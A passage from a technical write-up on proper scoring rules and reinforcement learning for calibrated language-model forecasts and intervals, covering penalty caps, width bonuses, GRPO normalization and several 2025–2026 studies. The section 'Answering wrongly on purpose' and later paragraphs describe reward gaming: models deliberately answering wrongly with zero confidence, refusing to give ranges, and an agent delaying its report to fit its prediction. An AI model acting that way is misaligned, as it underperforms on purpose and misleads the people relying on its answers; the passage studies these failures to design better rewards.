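A single bad miss can produce a very large penalty, so a developer may want to cap it. With the log score, a cap removes the protection just described. The penalty for a very narrow density is then at most the cap, while a bonus in log width grows without limit as the density narrows and eventually exceeds any finite penalty. The best spread is therefore zero at any κ.

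A cap on the penalty can also reward narrowness, even without a bonus. Suppose a developer caps the log score's penalty at 10 points, as one flu contest did, and the grid forecaster states her density in kilowatts. Her standard deviation is 10,000 kilowatts, so even an outcome exactly at her mean would receive a penalty of 10.1 points without the cap. Her honest forecast therefore receives the 10-point penalty every time. She can reduce it only by stating a narrower density and hoping that the outcome lands near its centre. In megawatts, her honest forecast receives an average penalty of 3.7 points, and the cap almost never applies.

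Capping the interval score's penalty for a miss brings back the hit-and-width paradox, because all misses beyond the cap receive the same penalty. If the cap is 100 points, a forecaster who gives a single number can never lose more than 100. If her forecast has a standard deviation of 40 megawatts, her honest 90% interval is 132 megawatts wide and loses 132 points for its width alone, so she scores better by giving a single number.

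### A bonus for giving a single number

Raters might also prefer one number to a range. Suppose a single number earns a fixed bonus of B points and a range of any width earns none. Under the 90% interval score, the expected penalty is 4.1σ for the honest range and 16.0σ for a single number, so the single number has the higher expected reward once B exceeds about 11.8σ.

For the grid, that is 118 points in megawatts and 0.118 in gigawatts. The reward difference of 0.41 from the first section's example would be far too small to matter in megawatts but more than enough in gigawatts. In a mix of questions, the quantities with the smallest spread in their chosen units are the most exposed, so a rate recorded as 0.04 is much more exposed than the same rate recorded as 4%.

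Scoring the logarithms of the interval's ends and the outcome, as Qin and Andriushchenko do in their benchmark, removes the dependence on units. The σ in the formula then becomes a relative uncertainty, and a bonus of 0.41 beats the honest interval only when σ is below about 0.034, or roughly 3% of the value. A false single number does relatively little harm there, since the model already knows the answer to within a few percent. The method works only for positive quantities. *Evolving with Open Worlds* avoids mixing scales by keeping each score in its own units and comparing systems only within a question. That ranks systems fairly, but if a developer used the raw scores as a reward, the effect of a fixed bonus would still depend on each question's scale.

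Using logarithms in the score can also backfire if raters reward narrowness in plain units, with a bonus of λ for each unit of width removed. For a quantity around 1,000, a small change in the logarithm corresponds to a change about 1,000 times as large in the quantity itself, so the share of misses is about α(1 + 1,000λ). A λ of 0.01 would then collapse a 90% interval, although it would hardly affect the interval for a quantity around 1. If the score uses plain units and the bonus depends on relative width, the intervals for small quantities are at risk instead.

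The table shows how each score responds to the three kinds of bonus at the 90% level when the belief is a normal distribution. The scores in the first two rows are incomplete and need the bonus to limit the interval's width.

| Score | λ per unit of width | κ per unit of log width | B for a single number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point for a hit | Coverage falls as σ grows; single number once λσ passes 0.40 | Single number at any κ | Wins above 1 point |
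| Error divided by width | Width is √(0.80σ/λ); never a single number | Width is 0.80σ/κ; never a single number | Never wins |
| Interval score | Misses are 10% × (1 + λ); single number at λ = 9 | Single number at any κ | Wins above 11.8σ |
| Two pinball losses, added | Misses are 10% + 2λ; single number at λ = 0.45 | Single number at any κ | Wins above 0.59σ |
| Weighted interval score, three intervals | Misses are 10% + 7λ; single number at λ = 0.13 | Single number at any κ | Wins above 0.34σ |
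| CRPS, normal forecast | Single number at λ = 0.17 | Single number at any κ | Wins above 0.23σ |
| Log score, normal forecast | Coverage falls as σ grows; never a single number | Spread is σ/√(1 + κ); never a single number | Never wins |
| Log score capped at 10, σ = 10 | Nearly a single number once λ is large enough | Single number at any κ | Wins above about 6.3 points |

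## Do models trained on proper scores stay calibrated?

Under a proper score, honest forecasts get the best expected score, but training can stop before a model learns to give them, and a model that has learned to may not do so on unfamiliar questions. Most experiments on this have tested confidence in an answer or probabilities for yes-or-no questions, and fewer have tested numerical forecasts.

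### Five proper scores on the same questions

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B five times, each with a different proper score as the reward. The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One was whether the March 2026 report would show a yearly rise of at least 4% in US consumer prices. The model received summaries of articles from before a cutoff date and output a probability, which a program scored against what happened later. All five runs used the same 7,076 questions and settings, and each lasted 200 training steps.

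One reward was the log score. Another was the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. A third, the spherical score, divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of yes and no. The other two rewards belong to a family in which the designer chooses where mistakes matter most. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on probabilities near 50%.

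Turtel and colleagues found that calibration error fell under every reward, from 0.110 before training to between 0.043 for the log score and 0.095 for Beta(8,8). To calculate the error, they sorted forecasts on 965 new questions into ten bins by stated probability, then averaged the gap between each bin's average forecast and the share of its events that happened.

Most of the rewards had only one training run, so small differences between them may be luck. But Turtel and colleagues trained three models on the log score and three on the Brier score. The calibration errors ranged from 0.031 to 0.063 for the log score and from 0.059 to 0.073 for the Brier score, so the log score probably calibrates this model slightly better. In the main comparison, the Brier-trained model was the best at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't, but over three runs the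 two rewards tied on that measure, and the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score.

One difference did hold up in the extra runs. In a statistical breakdown of the errors, the Brier-trained models used more of the relevant information, while the log-trained models had less bias and less random variation. Low random variation helps someone who asks for a single forecast, but it matters less to someone who averages many, because averaging can remove much of it.

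### Why the same best answer can train different forecasters

All five rewards reach their highest expected value at the true probability, but they rise towards it at different rates. Suppose the true chance of an event is π and the model states p. Raising p by a tiny amount d changes the expected reward by

w(p)(π − p)d,

where w(p) is a positive weight that differs from one proper score to another. The sign depends only on whether p is too low or too high, so every such score favours the truth. The weight determines how much reward is at stake. For the Brier score it is 2 everywhere. For the log score it is 1/(p(1 − p)), or about 11 at 10% and 4 at 50%. For Beta(8,8) it is about 3 at 50% but only 0.002 at 10%.

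These weights affect how much the model learns. Turtel and colleagues used a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers each question several times, here eight, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Their variant does not rescale the differences between rewards, so if better and worse forecasts earn almost the same reward, the model learns little from them.

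The middle columns of the table show the expected reward a model gains by correcting two mistakes: stating 10% when the true chance is 20%, and stating 50% when it is 60%.

| Reward | Correcting 10% to 20% | Correcting 50% to 60% | Calibration error after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.044 | 0.020 | 0.043 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.045 |
| Spherical | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.054 |
| Brier | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
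| Beta(8,8) | 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.095 |

Only about 28% of the events happened, so the right forecast was often a low probability. Beta(8,8) gives almost no extra reward for correcting a low forecast, and the model trained on it kept most of its original calibration error. The two rewards that give the most for such corrections produced the lowest errors. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the models also differed in answer length, from about 360 tokens with the spherical score to about 2,700 with Beta(8,8).

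Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested the effect of a reward's shape more directly. They built a series of rewards for answering a question and stating confidence in the answer. Honest confidence is optimal under every reward that scores confidence, but some of these rewards penalize overstatement less than understatement, and others do the reverse. With three small models, the rewards that were more lenient towards overstatement tended to produce more overconfident models. The exception was a run in which many answers had invalid formatting.

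Training on ranges could have the same problem. The expected interval score is nearly flat around the honest range, so if a model samples some honest ranges and some that are 10% too narrow, their average rewards will differ little.

### Rewarding the spread of repeated guesses

A language model asked for a number usually gives one answer, but asking it many times produces a distribution. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, rewarded a model for the quality of that distribution. Their main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on five tasks: predicting the run time of GPU programs, the memory use of Python programs and three chemical properties of molecules. During training, the model gave 12 guesses for each question, and the reward was the negative CRPS of the whole set.

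Training needs a reward for each guess, not just for the set. Park and colleagues therefore score the full set, score it again with one guess left out, and use the difference as that guess's reward.

In the example, the truth is 5 and the model guesses 3, 4 and 8. Each guess's reward is the amount by which the set's score would fall without it. The full set scores −0.89. Removing only the 3 would lower the score to −1.00, so the 3 earns 0.11. Removing only the 4 or only the 8 would lower it to −1.25, so each of those earns 0.36. Although 8 is the worst guess on its own, it earns as much as 4 because it is the only guess above the truth. A squared-error reward would give the three guesses −4, −1 and −9 respectively, which pushes the model to repeat one central number no matter how uncertain it is.

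Park and colleagues compared 90% intervals based on the spread of the guesses. On average across the five tasks, coverage differed from 90% by 3 percentage points with the CRPS reward, 15 points with ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers and 42 points with a squared-error reward. However, they rescaled every model's spread after training, before measuring coverage. The comparison is therefore better evidence of whether the spread was larger on harder questions than of whether the model's original intervals had the right width.

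The original guesses were much too close together. For a calibrated normal forecast, the typical error of the average guess is about equal to the standard deviation of the guesses. On the three molecular tasks, the error was 3 to 8 times as large. If the errors followed a normal curve, 90% intervals taken directly from the guesses would contain the true value only about 17% to 37% of the time. On four of the five tasks, the guesses were also closer together than after ordinary fine-tuning.

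The training runs on program run times support the same conclusion. If the truth behaved like one more draw from the model's distribution, it would be the lowest or highest of the 13 values in 2 cases out of 13, so it would fall within the range of the model's 12 guesses about 85% of the time. Park and colleagues report that their reward raised the actual share from 37.7% to 53.6%, still far below 85%.

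One possible cause is that each molecule has only one correct value, so the best distribution, as Park and colleagues note, is a single point at that value. A model that partly memorizes the training answers learns to cluster its guesses tightly, and may do the same on new molecules, where its predictions are less accurate. This is more likely in their study because the test molecules had different core structures from the training ones.

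The way they estimate the CRPS also favours narrowness slightly. The credit for spread depends on the average distance between pairs of guesses, and they include each guess paired with itself, at a distance of zero, so with 12 guesses the credit is one twelfth too small on average. If the true probability below some threshold is G, the best stated probability F then satisfies

F − ½ = (12/11)(G − ½).

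When F is 5%, G is 8.75%, so a model that maximized this reward exactly would give 90% intervals that cover only 82.5% of outcomes. Leaving out the self-pairs removes this bias, but the bias is too small to explain most of the missing width.

### Forecasting in bins

Khan, Chen and colleagues (*GPU Forecasters*, 2026) also used the CRPS as a reward, but had the model write out a distribution in a single answer. Programs that search for faster GPU code generate thousands of candidates, and timing each one is slow, so they trained GPT-OSS-20B to predict how much faster a candidate would run than a reference program. The model did this by dividing 100% probability among eight ranges of speedup.

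Every version of the reward gave one point if the bin with the highest probability was correct. One version added 1 minus the CRPS, and another added 1 minus a Brier score over all eight bins. With the point for the top bin added to either score, a forecaster still expects the highest reward from reporting honest probabilities, because an honest forecaster's top bin is already the one most likely to be right.

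Khan and colleagues then compared the model's confidence in its top bin with how often that bin was correct, using 480 new programs. The calibration error was 0.441 before training. It fell to 0.410 with the reward for correctness alone, 0.416 with the CRPS added and 0.335 with the Brier score added. Adding the CRPS did not improve calibration beyond the correctness reward alone, and even the best model's confidence was far from its accuracy.

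Khan and colleagues had expected the CRPS to be more useful because it gives partial credit for landing near the right bin. That partial credit may be why it had so little effect on confidence. Suppose the right bin is equally likely to be either of two neighbours. Assigning 100% to one of them instead of 50% to each raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.25 but the expected CRPS penalty by only 0.036. Both increases are small compared with the full point for choosing the right bin. Khan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but giving the CRPS more weight would be a simple way to do so.

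In the experiment, the original model's more confident forecasts usually had smaller errors. Training on correctness alone weakened that relationship, while adding the Brier score made it stronger than it had been at the start. All three rewards slightly increased the average error of the top-bin forecast.

Neither the calibration error nor this relationship measures interval coverage. One could measure coverage from the model's answers, since adding the probabilities of neighbouring bins gives intervals with a stated probability.

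### What nobody tested here: written ranges

Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, use a different method, CARE-PPO, in which the model never states its uncertainty. They trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters to estimate the carbohydrates in a described meal and the price of a household appliance. The reward depends only on how far the model's single number is from the truth. One version of the reward is minus the absolute error, which is twice the pinball loss at the 50% level, so the model's best answer is the median of its predictive distribution. Another version gives 8 points for an exact answer and fewer along a bell curve as the error grows.

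The measure of uncertainty comes from a second network, the critic, which many training methods use to predict the reward. Here, a low predicted reward means a large expected error. Dhaliwal and colleagues found that the critic separated reliable answers from unreliable ones better than did the models' stated confidence or the probabilities they gave to their own words.

The critic was judged by how well it ranked the answers, which it could do well even if every error it predicted were half the true size. A developer could still build ranges from its predicted errors. If the critic predicts an average error of m and the errors follow a normal curve, a 90% range extends about 2.06m on either side of the answer. The developer would need to check the coverage of these ranges on new questions.

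None of these experiments used the interval score, or pinball loss at the two ends, to reward a language model for ranges it wrote itself. Park and colleagues came closest by using pinball loss to train a small separate network that took a frozen language model's internal representation of each question as input. This network predicted less accurately than the model trained with the CRPS reward on all five tasks, but they did not report its coverage. The case for training written ranges on the interval score therefore rests on theory and on related experiments with probabilities and repeated guesses.

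### Rewarding both correctness and calibration

Developers usually want a model to answer well and also to know how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and gave it this reward:

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − (q − (1 if correct, otherwise 0))².

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the best confidence to state is p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

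The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model couldn't answer some of them reliably. On test questions with all the key paragraphs present, the calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only on correctness. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the calibration error was 0.10 compared with 0.26, again with almost no loss of accuracy.

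The good calibration carried over only partly to other kinds of questions. On six datasets that the HotpotQA model had not trained on, its average calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone and 0.40 for the original model. But that was still seven times its error on familiar questions. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the model's confidence in contradictory answers often added up to more than 100%. The benefit also varied between models. For Qwen3-8B, the error on HotpotQA was still 0.23, compared with 0.36 under the correctness reward. A model trained on ranges for electricity demand may therefore not give well-calibrated ranges for repair times.

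### Answering wrongly on purpose

The reward needs a correctness term because the Brier score alone can favor wrong answers. Under that score, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence has an expected reward of −0.21. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence, it receives 0, the highest possible reward. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero while its calibration was perfect.

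Bani-Harouni and colleagues had earlier rewarded stated confidence with a log score, limiting extreme values to keep the penalty finite. Their reward didn't include correctness either. Damani and colleagues credit the same line of work with a way around the problem, which is to let the reward change only how the model writes its confidence, not its answers. When they tried this with a Brier reward, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08.

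Adding a reward for correctness does not always solve the problem, because it may be too small compared with the calibration part. Tan and colleagues worked out when it is large enough. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A model cannot gain by deliberately answering wrongly if

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for every c between 0 and 1, and f(0) ≥ g(0),

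where f(0) and g(0) are the values that the rewards approach as confidence falls to zero.

The equality makes honest confidence optimal. Because both sides must be zero or negative, greater confidence never lowers the reward for a correct answer or raises it for a wrong one. The last condition matters because of how an honest model's expected reward, cf(c) + (1 − c)g(c), changes with c. Given the equality, its slope is f(c) − g(c), which never decreases as c increases. If the slope starts at zero or above, a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward. Otherwise, a model with a poor chance of being right can gain by making sure that it is wrong.

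Damani and colleagues' reward passes, since f(0) and g(0) are both zero. If the weight on the Brier term is doubled, f(0) becomes −1 while g(0) stays at zero, so the reward fails. The log score fails at any fixed weight, because f(c) falls without limit as c approaches zero. A small enough weight is safe if the stated confidence has a lower limit above zero.

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows the model's accuracy on HotpotQA questions, grouped by difficulty, with some paragraphs removed, and on medium-difficulty questions from DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. "Giving up" means deliberately answering wrongly with confidence close to zero.

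| Reward | Giving up pays if the chance of being right is | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
| Correctness + Brier | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | Below 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + log | Below 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
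| Correctness + 0.19 × log | Below about 1% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 40.6% |
| Brier only | Below 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier score, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on the hard ones. This pattern would be expected if it stopped attempting mainly the questions it was likely to get wrong. Some of its answers were "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. A developer who checked only overall accuracy or calibration could easily miss this, especially if the model was improving on other questions.

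Models don't always learn to game a reward that can be gamed. On another mathematics dataset, the model trained with the doubled Brier score got 31.9% of the hard questions right, almost the same as the 32.3% for the model trained on correctness alone, even though giving up would often have earned a higher reward. Damani and colleagues also tried correctness plus the log score. Their model gave up completely on a simple guessing game, but on HotpotQA its accuracy was 59.5% and they saw no sign of gaming. The HotpotQA test may have missed gaming, because its questions included all the key paragraphs, and a model that gave up only when paragraphs were missing would still have done well.

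Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good training either. A model trained with one of Tan and colleagues' safe rewards, a mixture of Brier and log scores, reached only 22.6% on the medium DeepMath questions.

### Could this happen with ranges?

Giving up works when a model rates its confidence in its own answer, because it can deliberately answer wrongly and report low confidence. A model that gives a range for tomorrow's electricity demand can't change the demand. A forecaster graded on the interval score gains nothing by pretending to know less, so the score needs no extra reward for correctness.

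The problem can return if the range describes the model's own error. Suppose a developer asks a model for a best guess and a 90% range for that guess's percentage error, but scores only the range. A model that always guesses zero is wrong by exactly 100%, so it can state a range from 100% to 100% and receive a perfect score every time. Scoring the range against the quantity itself prevents this.

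Vague questions let the model choose an easier quantity to estimate. Suppose someone asks how busy the grid will be tomorrow without giving a time, and the standard deviation is 10 megawatts for the evening peak and 4 for the early morning. The expected penalty for an honest 90% range is about 4.13 standard deviations, which is 41 points for the peak and 17 for the morning. The model would therefore get a smaller penalty by giving an honest range for the morning, even though that figure is less useful. It could also reduce the penalty a thousandfold by answering in gigawatts, if the developer scored the numbers as written. The question therefore has to specify the quantity, the time and the unit.

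A model that acts as an agent may also control the outcome it predicts. Suppose it predicts that a task will take 50 to 60 minutes, then finishes in 40. Under the 90% interval score, its penalty would be 200 points higher if it reported finishing right away than if it waited another ten minutes. Its intervals could become perfectly calibrated because it delays reporting to fit them.

Refusing to state a range is the closest parallel to giving up on hard questions. If the penalty for a missing range is a fixed 100 points, the model scores better by refusing whenever its standard deviation is above about 24, which is when a reader most needs to know how uncertain it is. A larger fixed penalty only raises that threshold. Turtel and colleagues could penalize an invalid answer more than any valid one because they kept probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, which limited how bad the log score could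 get. The interval score has no such limit. A developer could instead score every missing range as if the model had stated some very wide default range, and then subtract a few points. The model could then always score better by stating the default range itself than by refusing.

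## Can the training algorithm undo a proper score?

Some training algorithms change the rewards from a proper score before using them, and the changed rewards may no longer favour honesty. GRPO, which Turtel and colleagues adapted, does this in its original form and can make a model overconfident even when the reward is an ordinary log score.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

The original GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question. It calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

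*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) gives the example of a hard question that a model gets wrong 31 times and right once. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.17. The right answer then has an advantage of about 5.6 and each wrong answer about −0.18, so the update strongly reinforces the one right answer.

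When every question has a fixed right answer, the division mainly changes how much each question counts, and the right answer is still the best one to give. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with large groups, the division makes training increase 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. An extra percentage point of success then counts about five times as much at 1% or 99% as at 50%.

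Forecasts are different because the reward for an answer depends on chance. All the answers in a group are scored against the same outcome, and their rewards may be close together under one outcome and far apart under another. The algorithm therefore divides by a different number for each outcome, which changes how much weight each outcome gets relative to the others.

### How probabilities go to the extremes

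Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, compared GRPO with three alternatives that leave out the division: GRPO with only the average subtracted; proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the reward and subtracts its prediction; and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group. The reward for all four was the log score of a stated probability.

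The paper's first test used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. A table of adjustable numbers stood in for the language model and was used to pick a probability between 1% and 99% for each category. With standard GRPO, the model learned to output 99% when the true rate was above one half and 1% when the rate was below. With the other methods, it learned the true rates.

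In the second test, Qwen3-4B predicted whether switching down a particular gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from a real experiment.

| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene data | Accuracy, gene data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

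A developer who checked only accuracy would have seen almost no difference.

For example, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model gives answers of 69%, 70% and 71%. If the event happens, the 71% answer's log score is 0.014 above the group's average. If it doesn't, the score is 0.034 below. The loss is about 7/3 as large as the gain but only 3/7 as likely, so they cancel on average and training doesn't push the model away from 70%.

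The rewards are also 7/3 times as spread out when the event doesn't happen. After the division, the 71% answer has an advantage of about +1.2 if the event happens and −1.2 if it doesn't. Its average advantage is 0.7 × 1.2 − 0.3 × 1.2, or about 0.5, so training raises the stated probability. The same happens at 80% and 90%, because the event is still more likely than not.

Bereket and Leskovec's own analysis doesn't require the answers to be so close together. For large groups, they show that the average advantage of a stated probability is roughly

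p (r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p)(r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀,

where p is the true chance, r₁ and r₀ are the rewards if the event does and doesn't happen, and μ and σ are the averages and standard deviations of the group's rewards in each case. When they simulated a model whose answers were spread evenly from 1% to 99%, the division did little harm. Once the answers gathered around the true probability of 70%, σ₀ exceeded σ₁, which reduced the penalty for overconfidence. Moving the answers further up made the imbalance worse, so the error reinforced itself.

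They found the same pattern in calculations with the Brier score and suspected that it holds for strictly proper scores in general. It does hold for answers that are very close together. Under any smooth proper score, the gain and the loss from a slightly higher probability have sizes in the ratio (1 − p) to p, and the division makes them equal. Switching between the five scores that Turtel and colleagues compared would therefore not remove this problem, though all five of their runs avoided it by leaving out the division.

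### Several possible outcomes

With more than two possible outcomes, the division can cause other errors too. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, proved that for large groups, each update pushes the model towards the probabilities

q̃ₖ = (qₖ/σₖ) / (the sum of qⱼ/σⱼ over all outcomes),

where qₖ is the honest probability of outcome k and σₖ is how much the group's rewards vary if k happens. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to each σ to avoid division by zero.) The target is honest only if all the σs are equal.

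Suppose the honest probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. If rewards vary half as much under the first outcome as under the others, the target becomes 67%, 20% and 13%, which is overconfident. If they vary twice as much under the first outcome, the target becomes 33%, 40% and 27%, which is less confident than the honest forecast and wrongly ranks the second outcome above the first. Ye and colleagues prove that dividing by σ sharpens the forecast whenever likelier outcomes have smaller σs. The σs change as the model learns, so the target changes too.

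In their experiments it did produce overconfidence. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from Zhipu, to search old news and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. After training with a log-score reward, the model's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division apparently made the forecasts worse. With a Brier reward, the scores were 0.763 and 0.673, but roughly half of the gap came from invalid answers, which received the worst possible score. Accuracy didn't differ significantly in either comparison.

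Several other forecasting projects leave out the division. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dropped it because standard updates could make forecasts extremely overconfident. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) subtracted only the group's average when training Qwen3-32B on the log score.

### What the division would do to ranges

None of these studies rewarded a model for stated ranges, but the same reasoning applies to the interval score and predicts a large loss of coverage. The figures below come from a derivation, not a published result.

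In the electricity grid example, demand has a mean of 100 megawatts and a standard deviation of 10. Suppose the model gives four ranges close to the honest 90% interval. If demand turns out to be 105, all four contain it and the narrowest gets a slightly higher reward than the others. If demand is 125, all four miss it and the widest gets a much higher reward. The table shows each range's reward after the algorithm subtracts the group's average, and then after it divides by the group's standard deviation.

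| Range | Demand 105, average subtracted | Demand 125, average subtracted | Demand 105, after division | Demand 125, after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 to 115 | +3 | −27 | +1.34 | −1.34 |
| 84 to 116 | +1 | −9 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| 83 to 117 | −1 | +9 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| 82 to 118 | −3 | +27 | −1.34 | +1.34 |

Before the division, the widest range gains nine times as much from a miss as it loses from a hit. At 90% coverage, hits are nine times as common as misses, so the gains and losses cancel and training leaves the range unchanged. After the division, a hit and a miss count equally, so training narrows the ranges until hits and misses are equally common, at 50% coverage. For the grid, that is a range of about 93 to 107 labelled as a 90% interval. A bonus of four points for each megawatt cut from the width would have the same effect.

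That calculation assumes that the model's ranges share a midpoint and differ only in width. If the two ends vary independently, the rewards after a miss depend mostly on the end nearest the outcome, which is 19 times as important as the other end. After a hit, both ends matter equally. Call the chance of a miss on each side q. The pressure to raise the upper end balances the pressure to lower it when

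18q/√(1² + 19²) = (1 − 2q)/√2.

The square roots come from the standard deviations of the rewards after a miss and after a hit. The solution is q = 0.30, so the range covers only 40% of outcomes. Coverage falls further if the model's answers disagree more about the midpoint than about the width:

| Level requested | Only the width varies | Ends vary independently | Midpoint varies twice as much as half the width |
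|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 31% | 20% |
| 80% | 50% | 38% | 27% |
| 90% | 50% | 40% | 29% |
| 95% | 50% | 41% | 30% |

The requested level hardly matters above 80%, because it changes only the size of the penalty for a miss, and the division removes most of the effect of that size. For the same reason, a larger penalty would not help much. Even an enormous one would raise coverage to only 41% when the interval's ends vary independently.

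The problem is even worse for a single quantile. With pinball loss at the 95% level, a higher answer gains 19 times as much when the outcome lies above it as it loses when the outcome lies below. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equal, so the model learns to give its median instead of its 95% quantile. If a developer scored the two ends of a range separately and divided each set of rewards by its own standard deviation, both ends would move to the median and the range would shrink to a point.

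Scores for a whole distribution should lose less coverage. Suppose the model states a normal distribution with the right mean, and its answers differ only in their spread. Under the log score, a wider distribution scores better when the outcome lies more than one stated standard deviation from the mean. After the division, training settles where half of all outcomes lie that far from the mean, instead of the correct 32%. The stated standard deviation is then about two thirds of the true one, and a 90% interval covers only 73% of outcomes. Under the CRPS, the threshold is 0.83 stated standard deviations, and the 90% interval covers 82%.

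### Testing the prediction

The derivation assumes that the model's answers are close together compared with its real uncertainty, so that outcomes rarely fall between the ends of different sampled ranges. It also assumes that the model can adjust each question's range separately and that nothing else in the reward affects width. The result for independent ends also requires a large group, but the result for ranges with a shared midpoint holds for any group size. Early in training, a model's answers may be too scattered for these figures to apply, as they were in Bereket and Leskovec's simulation with evenly spread answers.

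An adapted version of their artificial test could check the prediction with little compute. Each of 20 categories would have a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, and the model would learn a lower and an upper end for each. The experimenter would draw one outcome at a time, reward the ranges with the interval score, and compare GRPO with and without the division. Coverage should approach the level the reward is set for (80%, 90% or 95%) without the division, but end near 40% for all three levels with it. If coverage with the division stayed close to the requested levels, the derivation would be wrong, most likely because the answers never became close enough together. A second test could then have a small language model write the ranges.

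Calculations like this have predicted the results of real training. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studied a bonus for giving varied answers and calculated where training with the division should settle. Language models with nine billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the predictions for groups of four and eight answers.

Reinforcement learning may work with an interval score when the model has few choices. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (Ye, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes TabCon, a system that estimates the value of an unknown curve and puts a range around the estimate. Reinforcement learning with a reward that included an interval score helped TabCon get close to the intended coverage. But this stage of training only adjusted how TabCon mixed three fixed distributions, each already trained on proper scores, so TabCon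 had much less freedom to narrow its ranges than a language model does.

If the prediction is right, the simplest fix is to leave out the division, but questions with large numbers would then dominate training. A developer could instead divide every reward for a question by a number fixed in advance, such as the usual day-to-day variation in demand. Because that number is the same whatever happens, it changes how much the question counts without changing its best answer.

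### The pull of the starting model

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model can preserve bad ranges. Suppose a model initially gives 95 to 105 megawatts nine times in ten and the honest range, 83.6 to 116.4, the rest of the time. The honest range's expected interval score is better by 47.8 points. With a penalty weight of 0.02, the value in *Sample What You Say* (2026), that difference would be more than enough to eliminate the narrow range, though.

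If the developer records demand in gigawatts, the difference is only 0.048 points. Dividing by 0.02 gives 2.4, so training can multiply the odds of the honest range by at most e^2.4, or about 11. The model would still give the narrow range about 45% of the time. The penalty would equally preserve ranges that were too wide. But in Qin and Andriushchenko's benchmark, even the best models' ranges missed the true value too often, so if the developer starts from a current model, the penalty is more likely to preserve ranges that are too narrow.

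This penalty can't explain the overconfidence in the GRPO experiments. Ye, Zhang and colleagues used no such penalty, and Bereket and Leskovec used a very small one in the gene test. Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out clipping, which limits how far a single update can move the model's probabilities, as the cause, because changing it made almost no difference.

### Learning from one outcome at a time

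Even a correctly computed update can move the model in the wrong direction when it is based on a single outcome, because that outcome is partly chance. If demand comes in at exactly 100 megawatts, the best-scoring range that day is 100 to 100. These errors cancel out over many questions, but a short training run may not include enough questions.

Levy tested how much this matters with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model was rewarded for giving the correct answer. Another was scored against a random target. If the correct answer was 60, the target had a 60% chance of being 100 and a 40% chance of being 0. Levy trained this second model twice, with different random draws. In one run it did nearly as well as the first model, and in the other it did little better than a model rewarded only for formatting. Levy attributes the difference to luck in the draws, but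 luck may not be the whole explanation, because GRPO as Levy describes it includes the division, which pushes probabilities towards the extremes.

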